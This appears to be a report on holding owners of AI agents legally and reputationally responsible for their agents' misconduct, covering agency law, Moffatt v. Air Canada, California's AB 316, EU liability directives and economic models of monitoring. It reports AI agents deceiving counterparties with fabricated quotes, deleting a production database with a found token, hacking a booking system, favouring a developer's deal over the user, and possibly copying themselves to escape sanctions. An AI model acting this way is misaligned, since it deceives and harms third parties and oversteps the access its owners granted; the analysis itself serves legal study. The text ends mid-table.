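# Making Owners Bear the Reputational Cost of Their AI Agents' Misconduct

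## Why sanction the owner and not the agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code, book travel and buy supplies. An agent that does something wrong has no money to pay a fine and no career to lose. Many lawyers and regulators therefore want the misconduct to count against the agent's owner, the person or firm that deploys it and on whose behalf it acts. The owner may lose customers, pay more for credit or forfeit a licence. Supporters of such sanctions hope that these risks will lead owners to choose their agents carefully and keep them in check. Whether owners respond this way is mostly an empirical question.

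### A purchasing agent

Suppose a heating contractor with twelve employees uses an AI agent to buy parts. The office manager tells it to cut the cost of parts by a tenth before the end of the quarter. The agent writes to one of the firm's regular suppliers that a competitor has offered the same pump for 15% less. This is false, but the supplier believes it and cuts its price. To compare prices, the agent also sends many thousands of requests to a small website where a retired engineer sells spare parts for old boilers. The site crashes, which corrupts part of its database, and the engineer pays a technician to rebuild it. The supplier is a counterparty, someone who deals with the firm by choice, while the engineer is a third party who has never heard of the firm.

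The lie to the supplier is plausible. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids in a simulated vending-machine business and set a record on the test. The simulation does not prove that the model would do the same in a live business, but it does illustrate a difficulty in the example, where the contractor gained from the lie. Without some further consequence, the firm has a cheaper pump and no reason to complain about its agent.

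Several parties contributed to what the agent did. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues distinguish the developer that trained the model, the host that runs it on its servers, the software company that adds tools and standing instructions, and the user who types the request. In the example, the contractor is the owner and the office manager is the user; in a one-person business they would be the same person. The firm that sold the contractor its purchasing agent probably did not train the model, since sellers of agents largely obtain their models from outside, as Gabison and Xian (2025) observe in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*.

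The owner is the party that chose the agent, set its task, gave it its passwords and benefited from its work. Suppliers, banks and licensing boards also know the owner by name. These are reasonable grounds for starting with owners, though they do not rule out sanctioning the other parties. Gabison and Xian point out that users may struggle to judge whether an agent has a defect, and may be unable to alter the agent even if they find one. If liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply, this is a reason to hold the provider liable. The case for sanctioning the owner is strongest where the harm came from something the owner decided, such as the agent's task or its access to other systems.

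### Why a penalty on the agent has nothing to take hold of

Agency law, the rules on people who act for others, developed around human agents with something to lose. A broker who cheats a client risks reputation, future income, assets and, in the worst case, freedom. The law relies on the broker's self-interest for enforcement, and Cheong and colleagues argue that it cannot do so with AI agents. An AI agent has no income or assets. Its behaviour follows from its training, its safety rules, its standing instructions and the user's request, and a penalty changes none of these. If a court fined the purchasing agent $5,000, either nobody would pay or the contractor, as the agent's owner, would bear the sanction.

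The legal scholar Kolt (2026) reaches a similar result about the usual remedies in *Governing AI Agents*. A principal (the person on whose behalf an agent acts) can dismiss a human agent, but shutting down an AI agent on which a business depends may mainly hurt the business. Fines, prison and stigma deter only someone who cares about money, liberty or reputation. Kolt adds that many failures of AI agents are failures of competence. If the purchasing agent overloaded the website because it misjudged what the site could bear, a threat would not have improved its judgement. It is also not obviously wise to build agents that value money or freedom. An agent that wanted money of its own would have a conflict of interest with its owner, which is the problem agency law exists to contain, and an agent that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

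There is little direct evidence on how agents respond to punishment. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) found that sanctions in a simulated society did not change the sanctioned agent's behaviour, but the study used a single model, and one agent instructed to seek conflict committed most of the offences. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes that firms narrow an agent's standing after a breach, treats it as unknown whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct.

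Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, take the opposite view. They observe that agents already adapt to obstacles and setbacks: if one tool is slow or missing, an agent tries another. A legal penalty that hinders the agent's task is another setback, so a capable agent that learns of the penalty should avoid it, whether or not it is conscious or cares about the law. They also think that holding only humans accountable is not enough. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, few people would accept a legal system that could reach Wal-Mart but not the employee, who knew the plan and could have dropped it without losing anything. An AI agent's owner is often in Wal-Mart's position, because the owner cannot foresee every decision the agent will make, and reviewing them all would use up whatever the owner gained by delegating.

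This argument has some merit, but it requires an agent that lasts long enough to suffer the penalty and has stable goals that the penalty would frustrate. Arbel and colleagues accept this. They imagine identical twins, one of whom takes the blame for whatever the other does, and conclude that punishing the wrong twin deters nobody. To address this, they propose a new kind of corporation, run by AI agents, that would hold property. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise argues that sanctions could deter AIs that had property rights, but warns that a sanctioned agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the people behind a failed company start a new one to escape its debts.

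These proposals are for a different legal order. Under the present one, the purchasing agent might well avoid fines if the office manager's target subtracted them from the savings on parts. But the agent would then be responding to the manager's target, and the contractor would be the one at risk of losing money. Kolt cites a suggestion by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that the producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputational sanctions and could perhaps train their agents to take such sanctions into account. There too, the sanction would influence the agent through the producer, which has a reputation.

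At least one senior regulator outright rejects the idea that the agent is the culprit. The commentary *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, promised in September 2026 to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson added that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. Brinsa notes that no statute, rule or court decision supports these remarks.

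### Reputation, credit and licences

A reputational sanction is business or standing that an owner loses because others learn of misconduct. Suppose the supplier runs into the competitor at a trade fair and learns that there was never a lower offer. Without anyone bringing a case or filing a complaint, the supplier stops giving the contractor its best price and tells other wholesalers, who from then on want to see any rival quote in writing.

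The supplier might also stop letting the contractor pay sixty days after delivery and require payment with the order. This is a credit sanction, a term that covers more expensive or refused loans, insurance, bonds and payment services after misconduct. The contractor's insurer could impose one by raising the premium or by excluding damage done by AI agents from the policy. Lenders and insurers must learn of the misconduct first, as customers must, but unlike most customers they price risk as part of their business and can ask about misconduct on a form.

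Public authorities or professional bodies usually impose licensing sanctions, which suspend, restrict or revoke official permission to operate or practise. In many places a heating contractor needs a licence to work on gas. The board that issues it could suspend the firm, or let it carry on only if a named employee approves every message the agent sends. A board would probably not do either over a lie about the price of a pump, which has no bearing on boiler safety. A web design firm whose agent told the same lie would probably have no licence that a board could suspend or restrict.

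A court awards damages after someone has sued and proved a case, generally sets them by the size of the loss, and directs the money to the victim. If the engineer sues and wins, the contractor pays for rebuilding the database and perhaps for lost sales. A higher insurance premium pays the engineer nothing, but it requires no lawsuit, can last for years, and may be much larger or smaller than the harm. The difference matters most when the owner is judgment-proof, meaning too short of assets to pay for the harm. Such an owner has little to lose from a court's award but may still need customers and a licence. Lawsuits can also trigger the other sanctions by putting facts on the record where customers and lenders can find them.

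Reputational sanctions serve the supplier better than the engineer, because the supplier can withhold its best price from the contractor. The engineer does no business with the contractor, and so depends on sanctions from customers, banks or officials who care about harm to a stranger.

### Four conditions

For sanctions of this kind to constrain agents, four things have to hold:

1. Tracing: someone connects the agent's act to an identifiable owner.
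2. Cost: the sanction takes from that owner something the owner would miss.
3. Control: the owner can reduce the misconduct by choosing, restricting or monitoring the agent.
4. Response: the owner does so, and does not hide the misconduct or abandon the agent instead.

To see how the conditions combine, suppose the contractor's agent has a 10% chance each year of serious misconduct, outsiders trace half of such cases to the firm, and a traced case costs the firm $40,000 in lost business and higher borrowing costs. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.5 × $40,000 = $2,000 a year. An employee who checked the agent's messages for an hour a week might cut the chance of misconduct to 4% and the expected loss to $800. If the checking costs $1,500 a year, it costs more than the $1,200 it saves, so a firm that considers only money will not do it.

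Now suppose that for $300 the firm could run the agent through accounts that do not bear its name, so that outsiders traced only one case in ten. The expected loss falls by $1,600 to $400, so hiding the agent is worth the $300 even though checking it was not worthwhile. Doubling the sanction to $80,000 makes checking worthwhile on its own, since it now saves $2,400, but hiding then saves $3,200. Once the agent is hidden, checking it as well would save only another $480, which is less than checking costs. Harsher sanctions therefore make firms more careful only where hiding is difficult or expensive.

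The supplier knows whose agent wrote to it, but the engineer may find only the address of a data centre in the website's log. Arbel and colleagues note that even users and creators without malice would prefer, other things equal, that their agents' actions be hard to trace to them, because they risk liability. Easily replaced identities add to the problem, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines when reputation alone can discipline an agent whose controller can abandon one identity and create another with little consequence.

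Reputational damage may not deter an owner even when misconduct is traced to them. A contractor who plans to retire soon, for example, has little use for a good reputation. Another difficulty is that outsiders without internal logs can hardly tell whether a harmful output reflects negligence, recklessness or a calculated trade-off somewhere along the supply chain, as Cheong and colleagues point out. If an insurer cannot tell a careful owner with a bad model from a careless owner with a good one, it may charge both the same, so taking care earns the owner no discount.

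How much control an owner has depends on the kind of misconduct. Brinsa describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small software company, in which a coding agent deleted the production database in about nine seconds. The agent's instructions contained explicit safety rules, but it found an access token that could delete the data, and the platform did not require a second step. Restricting the agent's access would have prevented the deletion. Similarly, the contractor could cap the number of requests its agent sends to any one website, which takes little effort and would have spared the engineer. But a cap cannot prevent a false sentence in an email. Somebody has to check that the quote exists, and Kolt doubts that people can keep this up with agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. Other agents could do the checking, but they would have the same weaknesses. Gabison and Xian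 add that instructions can never cover every contingency, and that a model may flatter or deceive the person who oversees it.

No single kind of evidence covers all four conditions. Legal doctrine establishes whom the law holds responsible, which bears on tracing and cost, but it doesn't show whether owners behave differently as a result. Economic models predict response, specifically when an owner who weighs costs would monitor, but they rely on assumptions about the other conditions that modeling cannot test. Studies of customers, investors, insurers and lenders measure cost. Experiments on people who check automated work test control, and also test response when the experimenters vary how accountable people are for the result. Observations of deployed agents show how much owners supervise them in practice, but seldom why. Incident reports can show whether anyone identified the owner and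 what the owner lost, but they omit whatever an owner managed to hide.

The record of brokerage firms, permit holders and law practices comes closest to showing all four conditions together. But brokers and lawyers fear for their own careers as well as for their firms. If misconduct falls after a regulator punishes a firm, some of the improvement may come from this personal fear, which has no counterpart in an AI agent.

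## When the law holds owners responsible

The common law has two main rules for when a business must pay for a worker's wrong. Under vicarious liability, the business pays even if it did nothing wrong itself. Under negligent supervision, it pays only if it was careless in choosing, watching or controlling the worker. Judges developed both rules for human workers, and lawyers disagree about how well they suit software such as AI agents.

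### Respondeat superior

The best-known form of vicarious liability is respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". It makes an employer liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence or fraud) that an employee commits within the scope of employment. Suppose the heating contractor also employs a driver, who runs a red light on the way to a customer and injures a cyclist. The cyclist can sue the driver for negligence. To hold the heating firm liable, the cyclist must also show that the driver was its employee and was acting within the scope of employment.

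The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law that courts widely consult, defines an employee as someone whose principal has the right to control the manner and means of the work. The heating firm decides which van the driver takes, when the day starts and where the stops are. An independent contractor agrees to deliver a result and decides how to achieve it. If the firm had paid a courier company to deliver the boiler, and the courier's driver had hit the cyclist, the cyclist would normally have a claim against the courier company but not against the heating firm. There are exceptions, such as unusually dangerous work.

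The scope of employment covers the work the employer assigned and conduct closely connected with it. A driver who leaves the route to buy a coffee has made a detour, and the firm would probably still be liable for a collision outside the café. A driver who borrows the van for a weekend at the seaside is on "a frolic of his own", in the words of the English case *Joel v Morison* (1834), and the firm is not liable. Between these extremes, courts ask whether the employer could have foreseen that kind of conduct, and whether the employee was serving the employer's purposes or personal ones. The answer can depend on the trade, and Cheong and colleagues note that drunkenness during working hours can fall within the scope of a sailor's employment but not a truck driver's. A prohibition does not by itself protect the employer. If the firm had told the driver never to run a red light, it would still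 have to pay the cyclist.

### Negligent supervision

A claim of negligent supervision concerns the employer's own conduct. The cyclist would have to prove that the firm failed to take reasonable care, for example by keeping on a driver it knew had caused three earlier collisions. A firm that had checked the driver's record, provided training and followed up complaints would have a defence. But the claim does not depend on the scope of employment, so it can cover the weekend at the seaside if the firm left the keys with a driver who had taken vans before. Some industries have their own supervision duties, as brokerage firms do under securities rules.

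The two rules give firms different incentives. Suppose a court would consider it reasonable supervision to read a sample of the purchasing agent's emails once a week. Reading them daily would cost the firm another $2,000 a year and prevent $5,000 of harm to others. Under negligent supervision, a firm that reads them weekly already owes nothing, so spending the extra $2,000 would not reduce its liability. Under vicarious liability, the firm would pay for the $5,000 of harm, so daily reading would be worthwhile. The firm would also count the harm when deciding how much to use the agent, which is a standard economic argument for strict liability (liability without fault).

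Vicarious liability has side effects too. A firm can avoid it by giving the work to independent contractors, who may be unable to pay damages. Negligent supervision rewards care that an owner can prove, so the firm will want a record of every weekly check. It might also discourage the firm from reading more of the logs, since an owner who finds one false quote can no longer claim it had no reason to expect another.

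It is also unclear what reasonable supervision of an AI agent would be. The standards for brokers and surgeons grew out of licensing exams, malpractice cases and insurance. Cheong and colleagues find no equivalent for AI agents, because benchmarks rank models but do not give courts a standard of careful conduct. If people cannot keep up with an agent, as Kolt fears, a court may require very little supervision from its owner.

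American plaintiffs may nonetheless have to rely on negligence claims. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that the law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Calo still expects negligence claims to push companies towards better testing and controls, as they have in computer security. Another law professor, Anat Lior, adds that a claim can succeed even when the software is opaque. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. A court might reason similarly about an agent that emails a supplier a made-up quote.

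### Whether an AI agent fits

Taken literally, respondeat superior does not apply to AI agents. Kolt notes that the Restatement requires an agent to be a person, meaning an individual, an organisation, a government or some other entity with legal capacity. Riedl and Desai (2025) observe in *AI Agents and the Law* that agency also arises by agreement, and software does not agree to anything. The rule also makes an employer liable for an employee's tort, and an AI agent cannot commit a tort because it has no legal duties. A court could get round this by asking whether the same conduct by a human employee would have been a tort. The dispute is over whether courts should extend the rule in this way.

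The simplest argument for holding owners responsible is that a business should not escape liability by replacing a person with a machine. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. A company is liable for inaccuracies that its human writers publish. If using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to dismiss the writers even where the AI made more mistakes. Schneier and Sanders accept that some uses, such as AI lawyers and doctors, may not be profitable once companies have to pay for errors. They welcome a German ruling of June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. But the court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business, so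 it didn't need to decide whether the AI was anyone's agent.

Riedl and Desai see a more specific benefit in agency law, which has long dealt with incomplete instructions. Suppose a principal tells a human agent to spend up to $100 to send a document overnight, to arrive by 10 a.m. The agent may choose a $95 service over a less reliable one at $75, because the agent's implied authority covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may owe the principal $50. The same test could identify what an AI agent had permission to do, although the software could not repay the $50. Riedl and Desai also warn against treating software agents as equivalent to human ones.

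Herbosch (2025) defends existing law on different grounds, arguing in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that tort law needs targeted refinements, not an overhaul. Proving that an AI system caused a harm can be difficult, but courts face the same difficulty in medical malpractice, where nobody may know whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Inadequate training data could count as a manufacturing defect. This is a good reply to the claim that tort law cannot handle AI at all. It lends less support to respondeat superior, since a product is not an employee and product liability law mainly concerns the product's maker.

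Cheong and colleagues think that respondeat superior fits AI agents badly because the tests for scope of employment do not carry over. An employee's conduct usually falls outside the scope because of a human failing or a personal motive, and AI agents don't get drunk, tire or run private errands. This is true, but it does not obviously help owners. The frolic exception protects employers when employees pursue private business, which an AI agent doesn't have. If the purchasing agent lied to the supplier to get cheaper pumps, it was serving the heating firm's purpose. A court could conclude that almost everything an agent does while pursuing its task is within scope. Cases would be harder if an outsider took over the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that it read.

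Animal law offers a way around the problem of deciding whether an AI system acted within the scope of its employment. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard, who draw on medieval English rules about dogs, foxes and wolves. They classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether they have an owner, meaning a person or organisation that can answer for them. A city's advice chatbot is a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for its mistakes. A system that prioritises emergency patients is a pit bull, which also has an owner but needs closer regulation. Low-risk systems without an owner are foxes, which the law largely tolerates. Dangerous systems without an owner are wolves, and regulators might struggle to hold anyone accountable for them. The proposal requires neither motives nor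 an employment contract, but it works only if the owner of each "dog" is clear.

### Who the principal is

It may not be clear who owns an AI agent. Agency law assumes that one principal directs an agent, or at least that each link in a chain has an identifiable principal. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that the companies that design, build and market AI agents persistently influence what the agents do, in largely hidden ways, even while the agents act in the user's name. Lee calls these companies shadow principals and contends that agency law has no adequate tools for dealing with them.

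Riedl and Desai give the example of a user who asks a shopping agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. With an AI agent, the user may never learn of the lower price. It would be odd to call the user the only principal of an agent that was earning money for someone else.

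Kolt raises a related problem about subagents. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal seems to consent, or in an emergency when the principal cannot be reached. AI agents can create subagents to do parts of a task, and it is unclear whether the owner has authorised these subagents or whom they should report to.

The objection from shadow principals is strongest against making the owner alone liable. Employers pay for their employees' torts even though they do not fully control their employees' characters either. However, unlike an employee's old school, an agent's developer keeps adjusting its behaviour and takes a share of the sales. In the heating firm's case, the firm set the savings target and gave the agent access to its email, while the developer's training influenced how readily the agent would lie. The law can hold more than one party liable for the same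 harm, so a court can compensate the supplier without choosing a single principal. The firm's incentives depend on how large a share of the liability it would have to bear.

Lee concludes that lawyers should adapt agency law rather than abandon it. Cheong and colleagues also endorse the intuition behind respondeat superior, that liability belongs with whoever is best placed to manage the risk. Their disagreement with Lee is therefore narrower than the papers' titles suggest. It concerns which party is best placed to manage the risk, and whether the existing tests can identify that party.

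### Tools, joint plans and drift

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes to answer that question by examining how the person and the agent worked together. In tool use, the person controls each step and decides what to do with the output, as with a calculator or search engine. Ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings then apply.

In joint planning, the person and the agent share the decision-making. Sometimes the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means. Yao looks to the control test for independent contractors in these cases. His example is a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The man said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In other cases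 the agent recommends and the person carries out the advice, and Yao turns to professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, for instance, lawyers filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up.

Autonomous drift occurs when an agent changes its intermediate goals or takes unvetted actions without checking with the user. Yao compares it to a frolic and combines that comparison with strict product liability. The main example is a companion chatbot that, according to lawsuits, came to encourage self-harm over many conversations without anyone asking it to.

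The classification could decide who pays for the purchasing agent's lie. If the agent invented the quote to achieve the savings the office manager had asked for, the heating firm looks responsible. If the lie was drift, the comparison with a frolic favours the firm, and the developer becomes a more likely target for the claim. An owner could then benefit from giving an agent broad instructions and turning off its requests for confirmation, unless the court counts those choices against the owner. Yao describes a similar case, in which a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Its operator had given it wide freedom and did not review the post. Yao applies the categories to stages of an interaction rather than whole incidents, and classifies the operator's delegation of the work as joint planning.

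Yao would have courts use the log of an agent's interactions to find where it departed from its task. Yao also proposes a duty of care for developers, under which their agents should check the limits of their instructions, disclose uncertainty, confirm important steps and keep a log fit for use as evidence.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Commentators often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, as proof that companies must answer for their AI. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The reply linked to another page of the website, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and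 back, applied for the refund within a week and then spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a $200 coupon.

The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this a "remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. Schneier and Sanders attribute to Air Canada the argument that the chatbot was a separate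 legal entity, but the phrase is Rivers's summary of the airline's argument, which the airline had not explained.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for its own failure to take reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, not under respondeat superior. A careful airline could therefore have won in principle, but Rivers set a demanding standard. The decision doesn't discuss how Air Canada had tested or monitored the chatbot, and the airline provided no information about it. Rivers relied on the fact that two parts of the website disagreed and Air Canada could not explain why customers should have trusted one over the other. The result was close to what strict liability would have produced. An owner with good records of its testing might do better, but *Moffatt* doesn't settle the point.

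The decision also does not bind other courts. In a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The decision's reasoning covers only part of what agents do. Rivers derived the duty of care from the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer. The supplier that believed the heating firm's false quote has a commercial relationship with the firm and could make a similar argument. The engineer whose website crashed has no such relationship and would need another basis for a duty.

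### Statutes, directives and regulators

California has since barred the autonomy argument by statute. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, passed as AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". The prohibition may have changed few outcomes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2025 analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)*, found no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, and its only example of an attempt is Air Canada's.

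Defendants can still raise other defences. While the bill was before the committee, the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that it would exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The enacted text expressly permits evidence on all three. If the engineer sued in California, the heating firm could not plead that its agent had acted on its own, but it could still argue that no reasonable business would have expected a purchasing agent to crash a website, or that the vendor should have limited the number of requests.

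The foreseeability argument closely resembles the autonomy defence, because the more erratic an agent is, the harder its acts are to foresee. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how generally a court describes it. Yao discusses Lior's suggestion that AI failures are foreseeable as a class even when nobody could have predicted the particular one. Yao agrees that this helps establish a duty of care, but not that it shows how to divide fault among several parties.

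The European Union abandoned its most direct attempt to help people sue over AI, the AI Liability Directive. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 to give procedural help to claimants who had no contract with the defendant. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. It formally did so in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. Each country's own law therefore still largely governs claims that an owner was careless.

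The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), remains in place, but it mostly targets defendants other than the owners of agents. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely, though the defendant can rebut the presumption. The manufacturer is the main party liable, but importers, distributors and others may have to pay in its place. A business that merely uses an agent is not among these parties, but it may become liable if it builds an agent for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's and puts that into service.

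If the purchasing agent's victims lived in Europe, neither could recover even from the manufacturer under the directive. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally. The supplier is a company, and selling a pump too cheaply is not a covered loss. The engineer is a natural person, but the corrupted database belonged to a business. Both would have to rely on national law, which the directive leaves in place.

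In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies without waiting for a victim to sue. Chairman Ferguson's refusal to treat AI agents as the culprits suggests it may do so. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan understands the position to be that companies are liable under consumer protection law for what their agents do, but doubts that criminal hacking laws reach as far. Hacking offences usually require intent. Axios reports that an Australian asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. A prosecutor would struggle to show that the user intended this.

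Ferguson has read the Commission's powers more narrowly before. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's authority. The two positions are compatible if the Commission pursues companies for what their own agents do but not for what their customers do. A later chairman could still take another view.

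The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The act would probably put part of the cost of the engineer's crashed website on the company that trained the model, whichever business had deployed the agent. The engineer would then have a richer defendant to sue, but the heating firm might have less reason to cap its agent's requests, depending on how courts divided the damages.

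These texts establish who can be made to pay, but they contain almost no information about how owners respond. The California committee writes that the threat of liability leads organisations to invest in safety and testing, but it cites no study of organisations that did. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, which is a trivial sum for an airline. According to the decision, the airline noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but this was a year before the ruling, after Moffatt had sent in a screenshot.

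## Economic models of how closely owners monitor

Since the 1980s, economists have modelled how a cost-conscious business behaves when it must pay for someone else's wrongs. Their models predict how much an owner would spend on checking an agent, given the cost of checking and how much the owner would lose from misconduct. The predictions depend heavily on the assumptions, but they are specific enough to show when a sanction would not affect monitoring.

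### When liability for another's acts leads to more care

Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, compares a rule under which only the agent is liable with one under which the victim can also collect from the principal. If the agent can pay every judgment and contracts cost little to write, the choice of rule hardly matters, because the principal and agent can agree on who bears the loss. The choice does matter when the agent cannot pay, because the agent then risks only what it owns and takes too little care. The principal also has a reason to use such agents, since victims bear part of the losses its business causes. The problem is most extreme with an AI agent, which owns nothing.

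Making the principal liable works best when the principal can easily see how careful the agent is, because it can then order precautions and dismiss an agent that ignores them. Otherwise, it has to reward the agent when nothing goes wrong or penalise it when something does, and a penalty does little to deter an agent without money. Sykes finds that long relationships help because the principal can threaten to cut the agent's future pay or dismiss it, whereas bankruptcy law largely prevents courts from taking the agent's future income.

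The heating firm can use few of these tools on its purchasing agent, but it can watch the agent and restrict what it can do. The cost of watching therefore matters even more than in Sykes's examples of truckers and subcontractors. Logs make it cheaper to record an AI agent's actions than a driver's, but somebody still has to read the logs and recognise a false quote.

Sykes also distinguishes customers from strangers. If customers know how careful each business's agents are, they pay a careless business less, so the liability rule adds little incentive for care. Customers who lack this information, or ignore it because the risk seems small, give the business no more reason for care than strangers do. The supplier will therefore impose a reputational sanction only if it learns about the false quote and thinks it worth acting on.

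### Delegating and checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. The worker's institution, such as a hospital, typically loses more than the worker does when the task goes wrong. An AI agent's owner is in a position similar to the worker's, since the owner decides how much to check and other people bear part of the harm.

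The worker chooses the probability d of handing the task to the AI and the effort s to put into checking its output, both between 0 and 1. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. Workers differ in their ability α to spot the AI's errors and in how easily they can do the task themselves.

A detection function gives the share of the AI's errors that a worker catches with effort s. A common form is

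φ(s) = 1 − exp(−αs),

where exp is the exponential function. Without effort the worker catches nothing, and each further unit of effort catches less than the one before. If α is 2, an effort of 0.5 catches 63% of errors and an effort of 1 catches 86%.

The verification surplus is the worker's gain from checking, after subtracting what the checking costs:

Φ(s) = (1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s).

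Here p_a and p_w are the chances that the AI and the worker get the task right, b is the worker's benefit from success, and ℓ is the worker's loss from failure. Doing the task by hand costs C_w, and checking costs C_v(s). The first factor is how often there is an error to find. The square bracket is the value of finding one, since redoing the task turns a failure into a success with probability p_w but costs C_w. A sanction on the worker would raise ℓ and so make checking more valuable. The worker picks the checking effort with the largest surplus, and doesn't check at all if even the first few minutes cost more than they bring in.

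Depending on their abilities, workers in this model do the task themselves, delegate it and check it, or delegate it without checking. Small changes can make them switch abruptly from one to another. For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in d, the amount delegated, so delegating either everything or nothing is best.

The default values in Huang and colleagues' plots illustrate this. The worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker. Handing over the task without checking loses the worker 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 on average but saves the effort of doing it by hand. A worker who is poor at spotting errors, and who values that effort at 1.0, therefore does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, handing over the task loses only 0.7, so the worker delegates everything and checks nothing.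 The AI's improvement therefore lowers the success rate from 75% to 70%. The worker gains 0.3, while the institution, which has 26 at stake on each task, loses 1.0 even after counting its share of the saved effort.

Nobody in this example is lazy or mistaken about the AI. Workers who overestimate it over-delegate more often. The sudden switch is less robust, because when Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the square of d, some workers delegate part of the work and the change becomes gradual. Checking also fades out gradually among workers who already delegate everything.

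The paper applies the model to one clinician reading 38 patient cases. The clinician was fully correct in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, but spent about a third less time per case with help. The AI by itself was fully correct in 36.8%. In the model, these figures imply that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The paper presents this as a way to estimate the model's parameters, not as a test of its predictions.

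### A worked example

The following illustration simplifies the model and uses invented figures. Suppose the heating firm already uses its purchasing agent for every order. Let e be the agent's error rate, meaning the share of orders in which it makes a mistake or does something wrong, such as inventing a quote. The firm spends s dollars per order on checking, which catches a share 1 − exp(−αs) of the errors in time to prevent any harm. Catching one is worth K dollars to the firm, including any sanction it avoids. The firm's net gain per order from checking is then

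eK × [1 − exp(−αs)] − s.

The first dollar of checking returns αeK dollars, so the firm checks only if αeK is greater than 1. If it is, the firm keeps spending until the last dollar returns exactly one dollar, at s = ln(αeK)/α. The share of orders with an uncaught error is then e × exp(−αs) = 1/(αK), which does not depend on the error rate e.

With α = 2 and K = $20, the results are:

| Agent's error rate | Spent on checking, per order | Share of errors caught | Orders with an uncaught error | K above which any checking pays |
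|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.69 | 75% | 2.5% | $5 |
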